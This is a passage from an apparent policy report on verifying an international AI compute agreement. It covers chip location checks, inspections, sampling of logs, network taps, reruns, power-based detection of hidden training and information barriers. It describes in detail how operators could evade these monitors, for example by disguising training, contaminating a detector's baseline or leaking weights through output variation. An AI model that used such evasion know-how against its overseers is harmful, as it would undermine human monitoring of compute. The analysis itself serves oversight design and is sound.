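Under an agreement, Beijing could declare the smuggled chips. Reselling them isn't illegal in China, and many probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres. But a full declaration would show Washington which smuggling routes had worked and expose the people who ran them to prosecution. Negotiators who wanted an honest list might have to offer an amnesty covering every chip on it, and it would be hard to persuade the US Congress to accept that.

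### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let a chip report where it is. The most discussed method, which Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, relies on modern chips' ability to prove their identity with a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the round-trip delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

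Scher and Thiergart note that anyone who extracted the chip's key could fake its location, for example by having another machine near the server respond in its place. A cheating owner can also keep the chip disconnected from outside networks, so the check works only if a missing response counts against the owner. The check cannot locate chips that lack the feature.

In the United States, the method is close to becoming law, as a measure against smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, but that version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last of the necessary committee chairmen agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress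 has passed every year for half a century. The bill, which was not yet law in early December, would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Nvidia resisted for a long time. In August 2025 it urged American policymakers to drop the idea of backdoors and kill switches, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (BusinessLIVE, *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors*, 2025). It has since built its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers, and it sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner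 status, while leaving it voluntary for others. On 30 November it announced that all cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use the tool.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who fails to comply. Even if all these chips are recent models, each as powerful as several H100s, they probably provide no more than a few per cent of the world's AI computing power.

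These American measures would do little for a mutual agreement. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, but nearly three-quarters of recent AI computing power has stayed in the country. Chinese officials would therefore learn nothing about the stock that worries them. They already distrust the technology, and in the summer of 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over the proposal to put tracking in exported chips. A version that both countries could use would have to rely on servers that both trusted, cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and require both countries equally to tag the chips they keep at home.

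### Renting instead of hiding

A developer can train a model on chips that it does not own and that are in another country. When he opened a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, chairman Tim Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch's totals for China leave out such foreign capacity, which could be large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 are available for rent. One analyst derived this estimate by subtraction from public sales figures, and it does not show how much of the rental capacity Chinese firms use.

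A rented cluster is difficult for an inspector because the building is known and a location check would confirm that the chips are where their owner says they are. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The American rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November is a first step towards closing off rented clusters to Chinese firms, but an agreement would also have to cover American developers who rent abroad.

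ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a "know your customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Customers can get around identity checks by using shell companies, as the chip smugglers did. But a cloud company would notice a customer who rented 100,000 linked chips for three months. A careful cheat would split the work among several cloud companies, at some loss of efficiency.

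### Looking for the building

The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies use satellite images, infrared sensors and supply-chain accounting to find large concentrations of foreign chips. Physics makes these sites easier to detect, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Removing 140 megawatts of heat takes a great deal of equipment, and a site that does it by evaporating water uses about 5,000 tonnes a day. The site also needs a substation and a heavy power line or its own generators. Construction takes many months, so analysts have several chances to spot it in satellite images.

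Telling what the building is for is much harder. Satellite images can show a warm roof, fans and transformers, but a data centre that streams films has these too. The cheating side could also put the chips in a disused aluminium smelter and use its grid connection, since a large smelter uses several times as much power as the hidden site. Electricity records would help only if inspectors could see them for each plant, because the hidden site's 140 megawatts is around one part in 8,000 of China's average consumption. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. On The Decoder's figures, the world's stock of AI chips averaged about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in January 2026, so a site full of recent chips might need well under 140 megawatts, even with cooling.

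Specialists consider these methods useful but secondary. Baker and colleagues list satellite images among the less robust supplements to their main methods, and *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that a state acting alone would learn only the broad shape of another's investment in computing and power. Outsiders can already learn that much. Epoch has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But Horinger is a known site, and a building's capacity is much easier to estimate once someone has identified it as a data centre.

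### People who know, and visits

A site with 100,000 chips needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might talk. Suppose 200 people know what the site is for and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. If only 50 people know, the chance rises to 61 per cent. A government would therefore tell few people what the site is for, choose them for their loyalty, and tell the electricians that they were wiring an ordinary cloud facility.

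Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, since they need no new technology. But how well they would work is unclear, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues say much the same about interviews, in which inspectors question staff separately and look for inconsistencies. How well interviews work depends on how well people can lie, and they warn that better lie detectors would be open to abuse.

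Financial rewards can persuade insiders to report hidden computing power. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines and protect them from retaliation by their employers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. This would be hard to apply to a secret state project, because there would be no fine to share and the informant would need protection from a government, probably including a way out of the country for their family. An agreement could require both states to let staff speak privately to inspectors, but engineers in either country would have good reason to doubt that their government would keep its promise.

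A tip or a suspicious image is most useful if inspectors can then visit at short notice, as the chemical weapons treaty allows on paper. A large data centre is hard to empty before they arrive, because 100,000 chips, installed eight to a server, make up about 1,600 tonnes of equipment. Even if the host trucked the servers away overnight, it would still have to explain the empty racks and the cooling plant, which would be strong grounds for suspicion but not proof of what the machines had computed.

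Inspectors can also be fooled about what is in the racks. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to switch on a random sample of servers and make each chip prove its identity. Nvidia's own checks are a reason for caution. Huang used to say that the company had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion, but in December he declined to repeat that assurance to a House committee. Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* that a sophisticated enough customer could have got round Nvidia's tracking.

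Detection speed matters as much as accuracy. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say servers reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025, and the charges became public in March 2026. In the ten months between, a hidden site could have finished three 90-day training runs.

### How small a site still matters?

A cheat could do the same 3 × 10^26 operations with a quarter of the chips, 25,000, by running them for a year on 35 megawatts. A cheat could also divide the 100,000 chips among twenty sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing 7 megawatts. Some efficiency would be lost because links between distant sites are slower than those inside one hall. *Verification for International AI Governance* deliberately assumes that this loss will be minimal, and concludes that inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect large training runs to scatter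 once an agreement bans them, though they expect the runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as they are legal.

Better algorithms further shrink the sites that inspectors would need to find. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years and about 3,000 in five. Those 3,000 chips would draw little more than 4 megawatts, and no satellite would pick out a site that small. Inspectors who tried to cover every site of that size would have to visit universities, banks and hospitals, and would meet far more resistance than at a handful of giant data centres.

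Negotiators could instead start from the number of chips they might fail to find and work out which limits they could still verify. The low and high public estimates of chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That many chips could perform about 4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, eight times the estimated total for training Grok 4. If Washington had only these estimates, it could not be confident that China was keeping to any cap below that level. Declarations, factory records and visits would all have to narrow the gap first.

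## How could inspectors tell what a declared data centre is computing?

When a state declares a data centre, inspectors learn where its chips are but not what they are doing. Only the operator has a complete record, and it may have reason to falsify it. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check that the declared jobs produced the models and outputs the operator claims, that those jobs comply with the rule, and that they account for all the computing the site could have done. Most technical research so far concerns the first and third checks, because the second depends on a rule that nobody has negotiated yet.

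### One inspection from start to finish

No public account describes a complete inspection of this kind, but researchers have proposed every part of one. In a hypothetical case, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips, of the same class as in the earlier hidden-site example, declares that for 90 days the site will run only inference, using three named models.

Before the period begins, the operator gives inspectors a list of the chips, a plan of the cables and a hash of each model's weights. Inspectors count the servers and verify the identities of a random sample of chips. They seal the cabinets and put cameras in the halls so that nobody can add or remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments could do this part immediately, since it requires access but no new technology.

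Engineers from both sides then install a network tap on every data cable that leaves the building and a meter on the power supply. They also walk the cable routes to look for undeclared cables, which the taps would miss.

During the 90 days, the operator logs the model, software, settings, inputs and outputs of every job. The log stays on the operator's disks, and the inspectors receive only hashes of the traffic as it passes. If the operator later changed a record, it would no longer match the hash the inspectors already hold.

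At the end, the inspecting side picks a few thousand hashes at random. The operator must send the record behind each one to a mutually trusted data centre, a small facility that both sides have checked and that releases only agreed answers. Machines there check whether the record matches its hash, rerun the job with the declared model, and compare the results with the log.

The inspectors then compare the logged chip-hours with the total available, which for 100,000 chips over 90 days is 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million. If the log accounts for 95 per cent of them, 10.8 million are missing. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in that time, roughly three-quarters of the estimated total for training GPT-4. Inspectors would still have to find out how much of the gap was due to maintenance, broken servers and idle time. The power readings help,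 because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

This sum also depends on how quickly the declared jobs should have run. An operator who exaggerated the time each job needed would have spare capacity missing from the accounts. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem. Somebody has to estimate how fast, at best, the operator could have run a given job on a given set of chips, and how much power the job should have drawn.

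### How many records to check

Suppose that a share *f* of the records is false and that inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of the records are false, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 per cent are false, 300 checks give them about a 26 per cent chance, and they need about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. The number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is roughly three divided by the share of records that are false. As with nuclear material, the total number of records hardly matters.

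The smallest share of falsified records that inspectors need to catch depends on the rule they are enforcing. In 90 days, the imaginary site can perform 3 × 10^26 operations. If every record covers the same amount of computing, an operator who falsified 1 per cent of them could hide 3 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of GPT-4's training. To hide a training run of 10^26 operations, the operator would have to falsify a third of the records, and eight random checks would expose that 96 times in 100. Sampling can therefore easily catch large violations at a declared site, provided that the records cover all its computing. Catching a small forbidden job, such as retraining an existing model for a new purpose, takes thousands of checks.

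The formula assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check exposes only half of the false records, inspectors need 600 checks instead of 300. Honest records can also fail. If 1 in 100 honest records fails by accident, 300 checks of a completely honest operator will produce at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. The chance is the same for an operator who falsified 1 in 100 records and whose other records all pass, so a single failure would not distinguish the two. With an accidental failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an honest operator would have a 3 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 checks and a 26 per cent chance in 3,000. Inspectors would therefore want to repeat any failed test on other machines before accusing anybody, and to judge the operator by the number of failures rather than by the first one.

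### What a network tap records

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives the most detailed public design for a tap on a data centre's outside connections. It uses passive splitters, which divert part of the light in an optical fibre into a second fibre so that a device can read the traffic without altering it. The splitters let each side watch the other's equipment. The inspecting side gets hashes of the traffic, and the operator gets a copy of everything sent to the inspecting side, so it can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes.

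Hashing alone would not stop an operator from hiding messages in the traffic. A sender can fill in some packet header fields more or less freely, and can also encode messages in the gaps between packets. The device therefore overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of the fields need random numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could hide messages in them. To prevent this, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, which are combined so that neither side controls the result.

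The two sides have to agree how much traffic each hash covers. One hash per packet would let inspectors check a few words of output at a time, but they would have to store an enormous number of hashes, whereas one per month would need almost no storage but force them to rerun a month's work to check it. The operator would have to store more than the inspectors. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips that served text all year would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data. The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, which according to the paper is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

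A tap on the outside connections doesn't show what happens inside. An operator could run a forbidden job between the declared ones, and the tap would make it difficult, but not impossible, to get the results out. Honest reruns of an AI model don't always give identical outputs, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation, and an operator could hide data in it. The paper estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. At a site with 200,000 chips, the leak could reach 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out of the site in under three days. This worst case assumes that the site runs at full capacity and the operator manipulates every output. The leak is still by far the largest weakness left in the design, and fixing it depends on making reruns more exact.

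Baker and colleagues also want taps between the chips inside a data centre. During training, chips constantly exchange adjustments to the model's weights, so this internal traffic is much more direct evidence than the queries and responses that enter and leave the data centre. But the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and nobody has worked out how to prove from the captured data that a cluster ran only the claimed job. The simpler outside tap exists only as a design, though its main components are already in service. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of similar devices to time-stamp trades.

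### Running the work again

In recomputation, inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work on hardware they trust. The idea predates most of the current proposals. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and that developers should keep a transcript of each training run. The transcript would contain the data in the order it was used, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from various points in the run. An inspector could load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the resulting weights were as claimed.

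Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed this into "proof of training data". One of their tests relies on a model doing slightly better on text it has just learned from than on text it has yet to see, which lets an inspector check the claimed order of the data without repeating the training. Their tests caught all the published attacks on an earlier scheme, proof of learning.

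Current proposals keep the reruns but rely less on the chip's own log being trustworthy. Scher and Thiergart, who credit partial reruns to Shavit, propose doing them in a mutually trusted data centre and using them to account for a site's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues still list as an open problem how to recognise code or data designed to fool a partial rerun.

Even an honest rerun can give a different answer, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits but perform vast numbers of additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling.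 *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, received the same request 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it was set to always choose the most likely next token. In training, the differences also accumulate, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but they are far too slow. One recent system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a small model with 7 billion weights, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

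Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far the operator's run differs from the verifier's rerun. To choose each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise is generated from a starting number called the seed, so a verifier who has the seed can recreate it exactly and should get almost all the same tokens. In their experiments, more than 98 per cent matched. Where the tokens differed, the verifier measured how far the operator's token scored below its own choice. Rounding produces small shortfalls, while a different model tends to produce larger ones.

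To set the tolerance, the verifier runs the declared model honestly on several kinds of approved hardware and records the shortfalls. Karvonen and colleagues did this with three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on two types of Nvidia chip, collecting about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. They then tried to detect deliberate changes while allowing honest batches to fail 1 per cent of the time. In the best case, the test could distinguish the real model almost perfectly from a compressed version, which stores each weight in 4 bits rather than 16, within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

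An operator might swap in a compressed model because it needs less hardware, which would leave chips free for something else. Most worrying for inspectors, the standard test on the 30-billion-weight model could not reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness of the output, when the tolerance had to cover both types of chip. It could detect them when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator. A wide tolerance protects honest operators from false accusations but also makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would therefore do better to insist on identical machines for the rerun than to widen the tolerance.

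A second version of the test compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal calculations and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model. But the operator has to record the snapshots while serving customers, and they show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. Neither version covers training. Karvonen and colleagues also did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check.

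Exact reruns may become practical sooner than these tolerances suggest. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable bit for bit, apparently with little loss of speed. If operators had to use such software and log how they grouped their requests, inspectors could require a rerun on the same type of chip to match exactly. That would remove most of the false alarms and most of the potential for leaking information through variations in the outputs.

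### Listening to the power supply

Inspectors can check the work an operator has logged by rerunning a sample of it. Power readings can reveal work that is missing from the log, because training and inference use electricity differently. Both run the model forwards, but training then runs it backwards to calculate how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chips then update the weights, which briefly changes their power draw in a recognisable way. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these phases together, about once a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, which found that an operator can safely plan to exceed its nominal power capacity by only about 3 per cent for training, compared with 21 per cent for inference, because the chips peak together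 in training.

The simplest way to tell training from other work is to read the sensors already in the chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. A program that had learned from labelled examples told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Over five rounds, they then disguised training in new ways and retrained the program on the results. The program caught every disguise it had been retrained on. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent of the disguises it had not been retrained on when these were designed with full knowledge of how it worked. When the job used several chips at once, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of unfamiliar disguises. The result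 for several chips matters more for an agreement, because serious training always uses many chips.

But these sensors report through software that the operator controls, so a state could send false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single chip, an Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, although they were new to it. It detected the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on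 the model. Adding a rule to detect when the weights change raised this to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers had designed the rule after studying this disguise.

A program trained on examples of cheating may miss methods that its designers did not think of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a program only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. Using the same type of probe and chip, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights, and the simulated cheating was not adapted to evade the monitor.

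The monitoring program learns from a recording of permitted work, and this recording is its weak point. If inspectors leave out some permitted work, the program raises constant false alarms, which they soon notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can learn to accept training and raise no alarm later. Inspectors can test for this by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm sounds, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every kind of contamination. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chips while making the recording.

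At one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 alarms an hour. Nobody could investigate that many, and inspectors who ignored most alarms would soon ignore a real one. Since a large training run keeps thousands of chips in sync, inspectors could disregard isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms at the same time. Nobody has tested this at scale, and something innocent, such as a software update, might also affect every chip at once.

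A single meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than 100,000 probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out how such a meter could detect the once-a-second rhythm of training, even as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, their method caught at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with false alarms at an honest site on one day in a thousand. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result, so a cheat would need two to four times as many chips, or as much time.

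These figures come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. The simulated site also uses nine-tenths of its AI power for one main job, so the results show little about a forbidden run that takes up a small part of a busy site. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computing of any type a given power reading leaves room for. As a rough illustration, if inspectors could predict the imaginary site's 140-megawatt draw to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 1.4 megawatts, about enough to run 1,000 chips.

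### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical, so that they have less to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Text is small, so a group can answer customers over a slow link. By the estimates in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 128 chips would send out about 50 megabytes of packaged text a second. In ordinary large-scale training, groups would have to exchange adjustments to all the model's weights at every step, which comes to two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each. Over a link limited to 100 megabytes a second, one exchange would take five and a half hours, and a training run needs many thousands of them.

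The method is attractive because inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing any code. But it would restrict a site's legitimate business, since video needs much more capacity than text. It would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent exchanges. If they cut the traffic a thousandfold, the exchange in the example would take 20 seconds. A slow link also doesn't limit what a group of chips can do alone. In 90 days, 128 of the imaginary site's chips could perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is only 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-4 but more than enough to adapt an existing model.

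### Security features inside the chip

The most complete evidence could come from the chips, which handle all the data and code. Many already have some of the necessary features. Secure boot stops a chip from running software that lacks an approved signature. Confidential computing runs a job in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, and lets the chip issue a signed statement of which program is running there. Stronger versions of these features could let a chip log its own work for later analysis, or prove that the model serving customers has the same weights as the one inspectors tested.

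Both governments would have to trust the chip, though, which is hard when one of them may control its designer or factory. A chip contains billions of transistors, and someone could hide a flaw during design, manufacture or packaging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concludes that no single way of checking chips gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Hardware flaws are also much harder to repair than software flaws. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips already in use might need replacing, which would be enormously expensive.

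A compromise is to put a separate security processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Researchers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job, or control which other chips it may talk to. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version to existing chips. Both countries could then examine one fairly simple device instead of every AI chip on the market, although they would still have to agree who makes it.

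### When training looks like inference

All these methods work best when training and inference are separate activities, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own answers, mixes them. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as writing it, because of the backward pass. But chips process finished text three to five times faster than they write new text, according to Karvonen and colleagues. If training gains the same speed-up, a rough calculation suggests that a developer who trains on every answer spends at least half of the chips' time on writing, and one who trains on only a quarter of the answers spends at least 80 per cent. A meter that reports inference during that time is correct, even though the writing is part of training.

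The update still leaves a trace if it takes place on monitored chips. One of the disguises Rahman and Tajdari tested was training mixed with large amounts of inference. Their program caught at least 87 per cent of the unfamiliar versions when the disguiser did not know how the program worked, but as little as 43 per cent when the disguiser did. Comparing the weights before and after is a better test because it doesn't depend on detecting the update as it happens, but it has to cover every file that affects the model's behaviour. Low-rank adaptation, a popular training method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, so the hash of the main file would not change.

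The update could also happen at another site, using answers that the declared site spends months generating. Every rerun would match, and every meter would correctly show inference. The tap would record large volumes of text going to the developer instead of to customers, so inspectors could notice, but a rule that simply allowed inference would give them no grounds for complaint. Negotiators would have to decide whether a developer may use a declared site to produce training material. Scher and Thiergart, who focus on the large initial training run, accept that a future agreement may also need to restrict inference and the later stages of training.

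### Six layers, and how independent they are

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They intend each layer to provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself once it is fully developed.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs and signed statements from the chip | Gives the fullest view of what a chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
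| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power and similar readings, plus reruns of declared work | Fits existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and methods that researchers have yet to finish |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple, and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
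| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | A state may be able to act alone | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

If three layers each miss a particular violation 30 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if a shared weakness disables all of them one time in ten, inspectors will miss the violation at least 10 per cent of the time, however many layers with that weakness they add.

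Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but some are more independent than others. Whether an engineer decides to talk doesn't depend on whether a chip is secure. Taps and sensors, however, may both rely on a mutually trusted data centre to analyse data and rerun jobs. If one side secretly gained control of that facility, it could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also share a weakness, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can also coach them for an interview. Counting six layers therefore overstates the protection somewhat, and a tap combined with whistleblowers probably protects better than a tap combined with a power meter that depends on the same trusted data centre.

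Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. If the United States and China signed an agreement soon, inspectors could count chips, seal cabinets, install cameras and talk to staff, but they would have only weak evidence of what the chips were computing. Negotiators might then prefer a rule that relies less on distinguishing between kinds of computing, such as a limit on the number of chips at a site or an order to switch some of them off.

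## How could a rival check without learning secrets?

Inspectors could determine what a data centre has computed by reading its code, data and model weights, but these are what its owner most wants to hide. An inspector who copied the wrong drive could leave with the product of a year's work, whereas a missile inspector with a tape measure learned little more than the missile's length.

### What a leak would cost

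The weights are the most valuable item. A trillion of them can fit in two terabytes, and a rival who copied them would save the whole cost of training. The training methods, including the settings, the mix of data and the order of the steps, might fit on a few pages that somebody could memorise. The logs contain whatever customers typed, including business plans and medical questions. If an army or intelligence agency uses the site, its requests could reveal its plans.

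The building itself is also sensitive. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report, is optimistic about inspectors who use only their own senses, since the layout, the hardware and its connections are what they came to see. That optimism is reasonable for model weights, which nobody can read by looking at a server, but less so for sabotage, because a plan showing the electrical transformers, cooling plant and cable routes would also help an attacker choose targets.

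Sensors can also reveal a location. A military might keep AI chips in a shipping container at a secret site, with sensors inside to show that nobody has tampered with the chips. The Oxford report points out that a rival could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when it appeared in the readings, and work out where the container was.

The inspecting side has secrets of its own. If a host learned the questions in a safety test, it could train its model to pass. Questions about weapons might also reveal what the inspecting side's laboratories know.

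### Information barriers

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer. Weapons scientists developed the idea for nuclear warheads. Radiation from a warhead shows whether it contains plutonium, but a detailed reading also reveals parts of the design.

Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on ways for the agency to check material from dismantled weapons. Detectors would take the reading inside a closed system, where a simple computer would compare it with agreed thresholds. For example, it would check whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and exceeded a minimum amount. A green light outside would mean yes and a red light no.

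Thresholds can't distinguish a warhead from a lump of the right plutonium. Inspectors could instead compare each item with a genuine warhead, but then somebody would have to store a secret measurement of the genuine one. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this, in which the host secretly loads each detector with a count before the test. If a genuine warhead would add 3,000 neutrons at one position and the agreed total is 10,000, the host loads that detector with 7,000. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 10,000, and the inspector sees a flat pattern that reveals nothing about the design. A fake would leave some counts too high or too low. The host can't adjust the loading to suit a fake, because the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item. A later experiment tested the principle on metal cubes.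 No arms control treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

The same approach would suit the power meters that could help inspectors tell training from inference. According to the Oxford report, a rival could extract data from a job by reading a chip's power use 1,000 times a second, even if the chip's security features protected the job. Combined readings are not dangerous in the same way. A meter behind a barrier could take readings as often as the inspectors liked, provided that only an alarm crossed the barrier.

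A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a rival can combine many answers. With 36 well-chosen questions, it could locate a building anywhere on Earth to within a square less than 100 metres across. With 256, it could learn an encryption key of a common length. Copying a two-terabyte model this way would take 16 trillion answers. Barriers therefore protect model weights much better than small secrets. Negotiators would have to limit the number of questions as well as agree on their wording.

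### Commitments: fixing the record in advance

A training run produces months of records, and inspectors need to know that the host did not rewrite any of them after hearing which ones they wanted. If the host hands over hashes of the records in advance, which cryptographers call a commitment, inspectors can detect any later changes, as in the earlier inspection example.

Suppose a host trains a model with a trillion weights and divides the run into 10,000 segments. For each segment, it records the starting weights, the data, the settings and the final weights. It adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash likely guesses and see whether one matched. The host then hashes the hashes together in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The host gives the inspecting side the last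 hash, which is typically 32 bytes long and commits the host to all 10,000 records.

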